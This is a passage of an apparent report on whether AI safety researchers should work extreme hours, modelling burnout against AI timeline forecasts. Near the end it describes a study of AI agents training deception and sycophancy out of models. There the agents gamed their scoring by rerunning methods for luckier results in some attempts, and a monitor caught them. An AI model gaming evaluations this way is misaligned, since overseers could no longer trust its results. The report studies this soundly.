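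Many AI forecasts extrapolate METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that forecasters should instead rely on how AI performs in real work. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where the work is messier and AI completes much shorter tasks. At an 80% success rate, he writes, the length of tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than these forecasts implied.

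Naam and METR could both be right about the present. AI can greatly speed up a project that people have broken into short pieces while still failing at long, messy tasks. But a superhuman AI researcher would have to do the long tasks too, so Naam's data is a reason to doubt that the present speed-up will lead to such a researcher within a year.

Past forecasts give some reason to lean towards earlier dates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it too. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, expecting in six months what took six to eighteen. In December 2024, the median forecast among over a thousand AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such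 as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. An AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, although mathematicians haven't yet formally validated the result.

These misses make it hard to accept the panel's 2050 estimate as it stands. However, Todd mostly scored forecasts of benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, and he notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, which forecasters have predicted better.

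Someone who can't decide between these forecasts could mix them, as Ord suggests doing with three experts' views. With equal weight on the middle of the AI Futures range, Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the chance of arrival within two years is about 31%, and the chance of a wait longer than ten years is about 38%. The weights are arbitrary and the milestones differ, but the decision is so hard because it's quite likely that the wait will be short enough that burnout would be excusable, and also quite likely that it will be long enough to make burnout very harmful.

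### Early work and late work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when an hour of work does the most good. The main reason to work later is that people understand a danger better when it is close. He gives the example of a researcher who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safer, then learns that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the same work anyway. She would have achieved more by waiting until she knew what was needed.

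Ord also gave several reasons to work early. A field heading in the wrong direction gains more from changing course sooner. A person who learns a useful skill early has more years to use it. Recruiting and fundraising can compound, and he thought an hour spent building a movement might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to happen in order because each step depends on the one before, though he was least certain about this last reason.

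Ord thought it plausible that direct research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much if done early. So he recommended that people concentrate on direction, skills and growth for the next decade and leave most direct research until after that. He allowed some early research, mainly to find out whether a danger was real and to win academic respect for the field.

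His advice depended on having a lot of time. At the time, surveyed experts' median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040, and the most prominent researchers' was 2050. If two years remain instead of 25 to 35, direct research loses much less of its value from being done early, and learning a skill may never make up for the time it takes. For example, a researcher who spends 10 of her 45 hours a week for a year on training gives up 22% of a year's work. If she then gets 10% more done, she needs another 2.2 years to make up the loss, so the training is worthwhile only if transformative AI is more than about three years away.

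Work that has to be done in order gives a better argument for long hours than Ord's essay does. Four people can't do four consecutive steps at once, but one person working longer hours can finish each step sooner. If each step takes 25 weeks at a steady pace, four take 100 weeks. With an output multiplier of 1.2, they take about 83. If the results are needed in 90 weeks, only the longer hours meet the deadline. But if 10 of every 25 weeks are spent waiting for computing time or a colleague's comments, extreme hours shorten the project only to 90 weeks, which leaves no margin.

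In 2026, Ord thought that AI safety workers might be doing too little work that takes five years or more to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students. He had hesitated to write another book because it might come out too late. But a book needs about five years to have an effect, and he saw only a one in five chance of transformative AI within that time, so the project kept 80% of its expected value. Someone who accepts the November forecasts would have to discount a book's value much more. Ord added that people still can't slack off, because nobody knows whether the race is "a sprint or a marathon".

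### Whether short timelines deserve most of the effort

A safety researcher can think transformative AI is probably ten years away and still work as if it were two. The argument is that her work makes much difference only if AI arrives soon, when few people are ready and the danger of AI taking control is greater because there is less time to prevent it. If it arrives much later, the field will have many more people and plenty of time to solve the problem without her extra hours.

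*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research group Forethought, examines this argument. It uses "leverage" to mean the impact a strategy would have if a particular timeline turned out to be true, and compares timelines in which AI research is fully automated in 2027, 2035 or 2045. Longer timelines give the field more time to grow and to understand the problem, so it could do more by the end.

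The note also argues that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is good, which may depend on when AI research is fully automated. If that happens by 2027, a small group could seize power in the rush. By 2045, according to the note, authoritarian governments are likely to have more influence. Its two rough estimates are that the future would be worth 29% or 54% more with automation in 2035 than in 2027. On these figures, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case.

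Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once may well meet this condition. If timelines are short, the field would lack skilled people and have little time to train more. Money is easier to use well when there is more time to build organisations, so Forethought advises funders to focus on arrival dates closer to 2035. It tentatively favours even later dates for people who want to make the future better if AI doesn't take over.

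So the note gives some of the researchers most likely to consider extreme hours a reason to concentrate on short timelines. The case is weaker for a newcomer, who would spend much of the remaining time learning. The note also says that its estimates, if made on a different day, might easily have ranked 2027 highest, so the figures of 29% and 54% shouldn't by themselves determine anyone's plans.

Researchers also have to multiply leverage by probability. If a researcher's work would do twice as much good in the 2027 case, but she thinks the 2035 case is three times as likely, she should give more weight to 2035. She shouldn't ignore 2027, though, and some work helps in both cases. Forethought points out that people who do urgent research together can move on to other problems if the deadline turns out to be later.

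### Why later work might be worth less, or more

The discount on labour, g, is the yearly rate at which one researcher's work loses value because more people, or AI systems, start doing the same work. Forethought estimates that the effective altruism community, which many AI safety researchers come from, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. If the safety field grows by 25% a year, it will almost double in three years. If one more researcher then adds about half as much as she would today, g is about 0.22. At 10% growth, g is about 0.10.

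Her work loses value this quickly only if the new people do the same things she does. If they need her to train and direct them, growth in the field can make her time more valuable. So g may be low for experienced researchers and high for newcomers.

AI systems could cause a much larger discount. In September 2026, Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share was 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the figure covers all its AI research, not just safety. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated Anthropic's automation data and projected that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive in late 2027.

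If AI systems can do a researcher's work cheaply in 2028, the hours she works after that will matter little, even if transformative AI is still years away. But if the systems first let her do more with each hour of her judgement, g is negative for her until they can replace her judgement too. If an hour in 2027 is worth three hours today, losing six months then would do as much harm as losing eighteen months now.

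Which effect matters more probably depends on the type of work. AI systems are already taking over well-understood engineering, where extra hours also produce the most. Both are reasons to do more of it soon. Extra hours add little to exploratory research today, and it depends more on judgement, which may become more valuable before AI replaces it. A researcher who mostly decides what is worth studying should therefore be more careful to stay healthy than one who mostly writes code.

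### Being wrong about the date

Anna Salamon's mistaken belief in 2009 that the field would soon outgrow her also affected how she worked. She thought she needed to work hard for only about five years, maybe ten, so she decided it was all right to cut corners. Thirteen years later, she thought she was still a non-negligible part of the AI safety effort. Cutting corners would have been a mistake even if she had predicted exactly when transformative AI would arrive.

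Valentine's LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028*, written in mid-2025, proposed a way to catch such mistakes. Valentine suggested that if the situation in January 2028 still felt basically the same as it did in mid-2025, people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction an investor gives in advance to sell if the price falls too far.

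Valentine suspected that some of the fear came from people's own distress, which would make the danger always seem to be growing. Valentine also argued that frightening people makes sense when a house is on fire and everyone has to act at once, but that if the house is sinking into quicksand over decades, it leaves them exhausted and no safer.

Oliver Habryka replied that an uneventful 2028 would hardly count against most people he knew with fairly short timelines, because they considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period. Another commenter suggested 2032 or 2034 instead, since growth in computing power would probably slow by about 2030. Valentine conceded that few of the forecasts could be tested soon, but worried that if people waited ten years to check, they would find new reasons not to change course.

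Other replies were about effort. One commenter thought people should relax more now and sprint harder as the end approached, with a few sprinting all the time in case it came early. This person thought sprinting now and relaxing in 2028 was exactly backwards. Another thought hard work counted for more in 2025, while governments and the public were still forming their views, but had tried working harder and burned out almost at once. The commenter who works 50 to 70 hours a week whatever the timelines also gave a practical reason. Deciding to work harder had never succeeded for them, and only projects with outside deadlines had made it happen, so they considered the choice of project more important than any forecast.

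Since Valentine wrote, AI systems have done much more in mathematics and research than most forecasters expected, so January 2028 probably won't feel like mid-2025 even if transformative AI hasn't arrived. But the date is still useful, because the November forecasts will be testable by then, unless companies or governments slow development first.

If 2028 begins without top-expert-dominating AI, someone who had given equal weight to forecasts from the AI Futures Project, Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute should reduce the project's weight from a third to about a fifth. The weight shouldn't fall to zero, because even the middle of the project's range left a 50% chance that such AI wouldn't arrive before 2028.

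Safety researchers who expect transformative AI later than it arrives lose a limited amount of work. If it arrives in two years and an engineer has kept a steady pace, she has missed about five months of extra work, using the best guess of 1.2 for m. A researcher on exploratory problems may have missed almost nothing. Neither can make up the lost work afterwards, and it could matter a great deal if it would have gone into a test that caught a dangerous model.

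The losses from expecting transformative AI too early are much more uneven. Suppose the engineer works extreme hours for two years and transformative AI takes fifteen to arrive. She gains the same five months. But at the best-guess rates, about 5 in 100 people on her schedule burn out and leave the field for good within those two years, compared with 2 in 100 at a steady pace. Each of the three extra people loses over a decade of work. Averaged over all 100, that is about five months each, which cancels the gain even without counting people who burn out and come back. The loss would be smaller if later work were discounted.

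Working too little is also easier to correct than working too much. Someone at a steady pace who learns that transformative AI is close can start working longer hours that week, but recovering from burnout takes longer than a week. This favours waiting to work extreme hours, as long as there is some warning. With six months' notice, the engineer could still gain about five weeks of extra work, rather than the five months she would have gained by starting two years before transformative AI arrived.

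Ord doubts there will be much warning, since he expects the uncertainty to last until the events are already happening. Anyone who plans to work longer hours later should therefore decide now what would count as a signal to start, such as an AI company laying off most of its human researchers. By then, though, it may be too late for an extra 20 hours a week to matter.

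## Calculating whether extreme hours pay

The engineer's example covered only two cases, with transformative AI arriving in two years or in fifteen. A formula can show at what point between them long hours stop being worthwhile, and how far that point moves when the assumptions change. The model below is this report's own illustration, not a published result.

One unit of output is what a researcher produces in a year at a steady pace. At extreme hours she produces m units a year. She burns out at a yearly rate of λ0 or λs, depending on her schedule, and produces nothing while burned out. Work done after transformative AI arrives doesn't count, so the better schedule is the one that produces more on average before then.

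The first calculations use round numbers to make the trade-off easy to see: m = 1.25, λs = 0.30 and λ0 = 0.05. With these values, long hours produce slightly more but burn people out twice as fast as under the best guesses for engineering, which were m = 1.2 and λs = 0.15. The best guesses can be substituted afterwards.

### If the date is known

Suppose transformative AI arrives in exactly T years, and anyone who burns out never comes back. At a constant burnout rate λ, the chance that a researcher is still working after t years is e^(−λt). Adding up those chances from now until T gives the number of years she can expect to work. Multiplying by m gives her expected output:

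expected output = m(1 − e^(−λT))/λ

At a steady pace, m is 1 and λ is λ0. For a two-year wait, extreme hours give 1.25 × (1 − e^(−0.6))/0.30, or 1.88 units, and the steady pace gives 1.90.

| Years until arrival | Steady pace | Extreme hours (m = 1.25, λs = 0.30) | Extreme hours, best guesses (m = 1.2, λs = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.88 | 2.07 |
| 3 | 2.79 | 2.47 | 2.90 |
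| 5 | 4.42 | 3.24 | 4.22 |
| 10 | 7.87 | 3.96 | 6.21 |

Extreme hours produce more work than normal hours only if transformative AI is less than about 1.9 years away under the first set of numbers, or 3.9 years under the best guesses. Under the first set, a researcher who knows she has one year gains about five weeks of work from extreme hours. If she has five years and works extreme hours throughout, she produces 14 months less work than she would at normal hours. At a burnout rate of 0.30, she lasts 3.3 years on average, so her expected output never exceeds 4.17 units.

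### If nobody knows the date

Now suppose that transformative AI arrives at a constant yearly rate δ, that the value of her work declines at rate g, and that she recovers from burnout after R years on average, then returns to the same hours. The comparison takes five steps.

1. Call the expected value of all her future work W if she is working now, and B if she is burned out. Because every rate is constant, W and B are the same next month as this month, as long as transformative AI hasn't arrived.
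2. While she works, she produces m a year, and at the rate λ she burns out and drops from W to B. Arrival and the discount together wipe out her future work at the rate δ + g. For W to stay constant, these have to balance: (δ + g)W = m − λ(W − B).
3. While she is burned out, she produces nothing but recovers at the rate 1/R: (δ + g)B = (W − B)/R.
4. Solving the two equations gives W = m/(δ + g) × (δ + g + 1/R)/(δ + g + 1/R + λ).
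5. Putting in m and λs for extreme hours, and 1 and λ0 for a steady pace, shows that extreme hours produce more if

δ + g + 1/R > (λs − mλ0)/(m − 1)

The left side adds up the three ways a burnout can stop mattering: transformative AI arrives, other people or AI systems take over the work, or the researcher recovers. The right side is a threshold measuring the extra burnout she accepts per unit of extra output. The rule assumes m is above 1. If long hours add no output and raise the burnout rate, the steady pace is always better.

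With the first set of numbers, the threshold is (0.30 − 0.0625)/0.25, or 0.95. If burnout is permanent and there is no discount, the left side is just δ, so the mean wait must be under about 1.05 years for extreme hours to pay. When the date was known, the break-even wait was much longer, at 1.9 years. The limit is lower here because a mean wait of 1.05 years leaves about a one in six chance of waiting longer than 1.9 years, and the losses in those cases cancel the gains in the others.

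With a mean wait of five years and a discount of 0.2, the left side is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 if burnout is permanent. This is below the threshold, and extreme hours produce 20% less than a steady pace. If she recovers in a year on average, with the same timelines, the left side is 1.4 and extreme hours produce 7% more.

The threshold depends heavily on m:

| m | Threshold if λs = 0.30 | Threshold if λs = 0.15 |
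|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 4.95 | 1.95 |
| 1.10 | 2.45 | 0.95 |
| 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.45 |
| 1.25 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| 1.30 | 0.78 | 0.28 |

When m is close to 1, she takes on the whole extra risk of burnout for almost no extra work. If λs is 0.30, a fall in m from 1.25 to 1.05 raises the threshold by 4. Shorter timelines can hardly make up for that, since cutting the mean wait from 50 years to one adds only 0.98 to the left side. Recovery time can also matter more than timelines. An average recovery of six months adds 2 to the left side, while the most aggressive forecast from the AI Futures Project adds about 0.9. So two researchers who disagree completely about timelines should often choose the same hours, if they agree about m and how quickly people recover. If recovery takes ten years, it adds only 0.1, so their disagreement about timelines matters again.

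### With the best guesses

In reality some people recover from burnout and others leave for good. If a share p never return, each burnout destroys on average a fraction L of a researcher's future output:

L = 1 − (1 − p)/(1 + R(δ + g))

Extreme hours then produce more than a steady pace if (δ + g)/L is above the same threshold as before. The best guesses were that one in five never return and that the rest lose six months. With these guesses, a mean wait of five years and g at 0.2, L is one third and the ratio is 1.2. This is well above the threshold of 0.45 for well-understood engineering, where extreme hours produce 11% more than a steady pace.

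The 11% gain requires her to work roughly 20 extra hours a week, and the figure depends on several guesses. The next table changes one input at a time and gives output at extreme hours as a percentage of output at a steady pace.

| Input | Unfavourable value | Output | Favourable value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 1.1 | 102% | 1.3 | 120% |
| Burnout rates λs and λ0 | 0.37 and 0.13 | 102% | 0.04 and 0.03 | 119% |
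| Work lost by those who return | 18 months | 107% | 2 months | 113% |
| Share who never return | 40% | 107% | 5% | 114% |
| Mean wait | 50 years | 107% | 2 years | 114% |
| Discount g | −0.1 | 99% | 0.4 | 113% |
| The first four rows together | | 84% | | 130% |

For exploratory research, however, extreme hours produce more over time than a steady pace only if m is above 1.08, with the other inputs at their best guesses. That is near the top of the range of 0.9 to 1.1 for this kind of work. At an m of 1, a researcher working extreme hours produces 7% less than at a steady pace, and at 0.9 she produces 17% less. A team that does both kinds of work could therefore have a good reason to ask for long hours from its engineers but not from the people who choose its research questions.

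Timelines seem to matter little in the table partly because a discount of 0.2 already gives little weight to work in the distant future. Without a discount, extreme hours would produce only 71% as much as steady hours if the mean wait were 50 years. The choice of g matters even more to someone who spreads her probability over several forecasts. With equal weight on the middle of the AI Futures range, Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, extreme hours produce 9% more than steady hours if g is 0.2, 4% more if it is 0.1, and 22% less if it is zero. The 22% loss is overstated because it counts work she would do after a normal career had ended. Still, a researcher unsure when transformative AI will arrive probably learns more from asking whether the field will still need her in eight years than from reading another forecast.

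Forethought's estimates of past growth would support a g of about 0.1 to 0.2. If her work instead becomes 10% more valuable each year, because AI tools multiply it or because she is still learning fast, the steady pace is slightly better even for engineering.

### When to work the long hours

So far the researcher has kept to one schedule until the end. If she knows the date and can switch whenever she likes, she can do better. Assume again that burnout is permanent. At any moment, moving to extreme hours adds m − 1 to her yearly output and λs − λ0 to her burnout rate. If she burns out, she loses all the output she could still expect to produce. She should therefore work extreme hours only while that remaining output is below

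(m − 1)/(λs − λ0)

With the first set of numbers, this is 0.25/0.25, or one unit. Working backwards from the arrival date, we find that her expected remaining output falls to one unit when about 11 months are left. So she should keep a steady pace until then and sprint to the end. Anna Salamon's advice about short and long emergencies, in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?*, follows the same logic over shorter periods.

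If the wait is five years, expected output is 4.51 units with the late sprint, 4.42 at a steady pace, and 3.24 with extreme hours throughout. Most of the sprint's advantage over extreme hours throughout comes from not starting early. On average, the sprint adds only four or five weeks of work in return for 11 months of very long weeks.

The length of the sprint is very sensitive to the inputs. Using the best guesses for engineering, she should sprint for the last 23 months if every burnout is permanent. If four in five people who burn out recover, after six months on average, the rule has her sprinting for roughly the last eight years. Following that literally would be a mistake, because the rule assumes that her risk of burning out is no higher in her seventh year of 65-hour weeks than in her first month.

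Not knowing when transformative AI will arrive weakens the case for waiting to start extreme hours. Under a constant arrival rate, she can't recognise the last 11 months in advance. Each month without transformative AI leaves her expected wait unchanged, so she never gets a reason to switch. She should work extreme hours from the start if δ is above 0.95 and never otherwise, the same threshold as in the earlier rule. With timelines as broad as Ord's, a few years without transformative AI could even lengthen her expected wait.

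The plan also fails if transformative AI arrives later than forecast. Suppose she starts sprinting 11 months before the expected date and keeps going until it arrives. If it arrives a year late, she loses her expected gain. If it arrives two years late, she ends up more than three months behind where a steady pace would have put her. Planning to sprint late therefore depends on a warning that is both reliable and early enough.

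### Published models of timing

There seems to be no published model of how many hours safety researchers should work when they don't know how long they have. The nearest models are about money. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) asked how fast funders should spend to maximize the chance that AGI goes well. In their model, a funder buys research and influence over AI developers, and unspent money earns interest but is of little use if AGI arrives first. In most of their scenarios, the funder should spend 5% to 35% of its capital a year for the rest of this decade, with the highest rate when AGI is likely by 2030 and safety is hard. They estimated that funders were actually spending at most 3% a year.

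They also tried adding a warning, which they call a fire alarm, after which the funder knows exactly when AGI will arrive. The funder's chance of success rose by 36% if it could spend 10% of its money in the last six months, and by 56% if it could spend 20% in the last year. They expected this late money to buy little research, since doubling it would speed up research by only about 4%. If researchers' late effort is equally hard to use well, m will be lower in a final sprint than in an ordinary month, and the sprint will gain less than five weeks.

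Their second model is closer to describing burnout. The community has a stock of capacity, such as skilled people and trust, which grows if left alone. "Crunching" means using up some of that capacity on work that helps right away but mostly goes out of date within two years. In the model, crunching uses up 5% to 10% of capacity a year if the median forecast is 2030, but starts at no more than about 3% a year if the median is 2040 or 2050.

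Under the best guesses for burnout, extreme hours would permanently remove about 3% of researchers a year, and a steady pace about 1%. The extra 2% would fit within either limit, but only if the community weren't also using up its capacity in other ways. With the high figures for burnout and for the share who never return, the extra loss would be nearly 10% of researchers a year, which would take up the whole limit for short timelines.

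Maximum crunching in this model begins after the most likely date for AGI. A commenter on the forum version of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found this so counterintuitive that they asked whether it was a reductio against the model. It happens because the model assumes that capacity grows by 40% a year at first, falling to 20%, so waiting leaves much more capacity to use later. A young movement may grow that fast, but one researcher's capacity for work won't double in three years, so the result isn't a reason for her to rest until the likeliest date has passed. Cook and Corlouer also point out that giving more weight to AGI in the next few years would raise spending at the start. The model for money has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each of his estimates, and sometimes only five.

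*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* uses a simpler model and reaches lower rates. It recommends spending 5% a year for the first decade if the median wait for AGI is ten years, and a peak of 3% if the median arrival date is 2050. Its rates are lower partly because it counts the value of money left over after AGI arrives, provided that humanity survives. An earlier draft gave that money no value and, under some conditions, recommended spending everything. The model of extreme hours has the same weakness as that draft, since it gives no value to anything the researcher has left when transformative AI arrives, including her health.

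In the comments, a reader asked how the result would apply to labour. The model's author replied that people can't save labour for later, but they can put some of it into recruiting and training others. The author's adapted model assumed a 20% yearly return on that effort and a median date of 2050. It put all labour into building capacity until 2050, and about 30% of each decade's labour into research after that. The author wasn't sure the adaptation was correct. Like the second model of spending, it favours late work mainly because it assumes rapid growth until then.

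*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) recommends nearly the opposite of sprinting late for another scarce resource, computing power. In its scenario, AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months, and people could lose control of it at any point. A lab divides its computing power between improving its AI, making it safe and serving customers. If the computing power for extra safety research comes from customers, the ratio of safety's share to customers' share should be highest at the beginning and fall by at least 10% a month while the lab can still adjust both shares freely.

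In Gan's model, early safety work is worth more because the knowledge it produces lowers risk for more of the dangerous period. In the model of extreme hours, all the danger comes at a single moment, and work done four years before it counts as much as work done in the last week. If Gan's model is closer to the truth, an engineer whose tests will protect people from systems already in use has a reason to do her hardest work now. In his calibration, this conclusion would reverse only if the productivity of safety research were growing by more than 5.5% a month. But his result concerns only when safety work is worth most. Researchers, unlike chips, can burn out, so they still have to weigh that result against what early overwork would do to their later years.

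### What the model leaves out

Any loss of judgement from long hours favours the steady pace. The 11% advantage for engineering disappears if long hours make a tenth of a researcher's output worthless, for instance because she spends one month in ten on a dead end that she would otherwise have noticed. Nathan Lambert's experience, described in Interconnects, suggests that this is quite possible. Some of this loss may already be included in m, since the lower end of the range allows for mistakes. But m can't capture a decision to spend a year on the wrong project, because her output that year would look normal.

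The model also counts all work as beneficial. In the earlier example, where a project has a 55% chance of doing good, long hours lose their 11% advantage if tiredness lowers that chance to 54.5%. If the project does more harm than good, working harder on it increases the harm. Both points favour the steady pace, mainly for work whose effects people dispute.

Fatigue that builds up can favour either schedule, depending on how long the hours last. In *A model of job-stress and burnout* (Ghosh and Meagher, 2024), chronic stress reduces a worker's capacity and leads to burnout. *The Economic Burden of Burnout* (Nekoei, Sigurdsson and Wehr, 2024) found that symptoms build for about a year before they reach a tipping point. A constant burnout rate of 0.30 per year implies that 14% of researchers burn out in the first six months of extreme hours. If hardly anyone burns out that early, the model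 overstates the burnout risk of a six-month sprint and understates the risk in the third year for anyone whose fatigue keeps growing. The Taiwanese hospital data are evidence against a rising risk in later years, since the yearly rate there fell.

When fatigue builds up with effort and fades with rest, *It Is Time to Get Some Rest* finds that under very general conditions, the most efficient schedule is high effort, then low, then high again. A late sprint still makes sense because fatigue after the finish doesn't matter, and an early one can make sense because there is time to recover before the next. The model's predictions matched the speeds of competitive swimmers well. However, swimmers know how long the race is, and a researcher who doesn't know when transformative AI will arrive can't time her second sprint.

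In *Worker Burnout*, Homer (1984) built a simulation that reproduced two years of his own cycles of overwork and burnout. In the simulation, the cycles stopped if he reduced stress or relaxed more effectively, and his overall productivity rose because he had more energy and worked more hours on average. There was also a particular limit on weekly hours that maximized his total output and avoided burnout. The simulation describes only one person, but it shows how working as much as possible each week can lower someone's long-run output.

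The model assumes that a researcher keeps a fixed schedule until she burns out. A real researcher can cut back when she notices that she is struggling, which strengthens the case for extreme hours. *How to Maximize Efficiency in Systems with Exhausted Workers* (Sariisik, Bastopcu et al., 2025) studies a system that checks on its workers and assigns tasks only to those it finds in their most efficient state. The best policy sets thresholds that depend on how fast workers tire and recover. A researcher who could reliably monitor herself and adjust her work in this way would get most of the extra output with much less burnout. But she would need to judge her own condition accurately, which the volunteers in the sleep experiment didn't do.

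The model counts burnout only as lost work, so it leaves out the harm to the person, which also favours the steady pace. Nekoei and colleagues found that people who burn out permanently lose substantial earnings, and that some of the losses fall on their spouses and children. Someone who calculates that extreme hours would produce 11% more safety research still has to decide whether that is worth the risk to her and her family.

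Effects on colleagues can favour either schedule. The researcher's extra hours can save time for people waiting for her results, but if she burned out, they would have to take over her work.

The calculation is also different for her employer. If an organisation loses seven months of output when it replaces her, its recovery time is in effect seven months, even if she never works again. With the first set of numbers, a five-year mean wait and g at 0.2, the organisation's left side is 2.1, well above the threshold of 0.95. Extreme hours therefore bring it 12% more output, while they bring her 20% less if burnout is permanent. *Incentives, Burnout, and Turnover*, a model in which effort now makes later effort harder, likewise finds that turnover can occur when workers are easy to replace. The field gains less than the organisation because the replacement usually leaves other useful work to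 take the job.

Finally, some projects are worth nothing until they are finished. Cook and Corlouer model something similar with an S-shaped curve for the chance of success, so extra preparation helps most in the middle. For a single researcher, a threshold can favour either schedule. Suppose she has one year to complete a test, with m at 1.25 and burnout rates of 0.30 at extreme hours and 0.05 at a steady pace. If the test takes 1.1 units of work, she can't finish it at a steady pace, but she has a 77% chance at extreme hours. If it takes 0.95 units, she has a 95% chance at a steady pace and an 80% chance at extreme hours, because finishing early gains her only a few spare weeks. Before extending her hours for a fixed piece of work, she should therefore estimate whether she could finish it in time at a steady pace.

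## Other ways to get more safety work done in time

If m is 1.2, the best guess for engineering, a researcher who goes from 45 to 70 hours a week gets about as much extra done as she would in nine ordinary hours. Anything else that adds the equivalent of nine ordinary hours a week is worth as much to the project, and probably more, because it doesn't raise her risk of burnout.

### Hiring

Many people want to do AI safety work. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 intake of its research fellowship and 126 (5.7%) got offers. Another 63 were put on a waiting list, although at least one group of mentors had ranked them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) cites unpublished figures showing that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. The essay adds that even the best ways of assessing candidates predict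 job performance only moderately well, so programmes probably reject some people who would have been good.

Jobs for newcomers are scarce too. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight safety organisations in June. Only 6% were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had an explicitly senior title. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that organisations lack senior people to supervise juniors. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before quality drops, so even organisations with money to spend hire mainly people who need little supervision. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows, a ratio few employers could match.

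Suppose, as before, that it takes four months to hire someone, who then works at half speed for six months. After seven months, the new hire has produced slightly more than an existing engineer would have added by working extreme hours. After a year, the new hire has produced five months of work, compared with the 2.4 months added by extreme hours. But if the new hire also needs five hours a week from a senior researcher whose time is worth three times as much, hiring adds more than extreme hours only after about a year.

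A second hire can therefore replace one person's extra hours if two people can share the work, someone has time to supervise, and the results can wait. One hire can't replace a whole team's extra hours, because five engineers working extreme hours add as much as one more colleague working at a steady pace.

When a senior researcher is overworked, it may help more to hire someone who isn't a researcher. If a new colleague takes over nine hours a week of the researcher's contracts, accounts and scheduling, the researcher gains as much research time as 25 tired hours would have given her. Kairos and Constellation, which train people for AI safety, say that organisations can usually hire finance, legal and personnel staff from outside the field, but that programme managers and chiefs of staff are much harder to find because they need to know the field. They report that research posts often attract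 dozens of qualified applicants, while these posts often attract between none and five. They published this when announcing their own programme to fill the gap, so they had a reason to stress it, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also describes research managers and senior operations staff as scarce. It points out that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, so some people who narrowly miss research jobs could be useful as research managers.

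### AI researchers

AI agents could add labour much faster than hiring could. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's research programme, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 could train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. These included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

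For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read earlier research and the other agents' results, wrote a short paper on a method, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five standard tests, and the agent used the scores to choose its next attempt. Another AI model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model. The researchers threw out any method that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

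The best methods reduced all ten kinds of behaviour, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety also had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their proposals covered seven of the ten behaviours, and the agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

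Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human proposals closed an average of 20%. But it also reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The agents also had an advantage because they could try about 150 methods and keep the highest score, while the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison.

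Even so, each agent cost only about $4 an hour in model use, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours cost about $960, excluding chips, which is what a human researcher earned in about six and a half hours. So working late to try out training methods by hand is probably a waste of an engineer's time.

The agents did no better when the researchers gave them a human idea to start from, so they didn't need people to suggest methods. People still had to choose the behaviours and to build and check the benchmarks. Training against a single benchmark didn't produce methods that worked more widely, so one hastily written test isn't enough. Someone also has to replace the tests as models improve, and to notice new kinds of bad behaviour that no test covers.

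This could make a researcher's extra hours more valuable. If she needs three weeks to build the benchmarks and the agents then need two days, adding more agents would save almost no time, while longer hours at an m of 1.2 would save her half a week. But designing a test takes judgement, and the agents will work towards whatever it rewards, even where she has designed it wrongly. They also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a luckier score. The monitoring caught those cases, but Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

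It is also unclear how far the results extend beyond problems with good tests. In an early trial on a more capable system, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. The trial covered the same ten behaviours, and nobody checked whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that much alignment research is hard to supervise. Agents could produce convincing work with errors that neither they nor humans notice, and a company could then wrongly conclude that its next model is safe. People would have to read such work closely, and the interviews by MATS Research suggest that experience helps, since senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it. For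 now, agents can replace a lot of late-night engineering, but they increase the demand for senior people's attention, which is already scarce.

### Support for researchers

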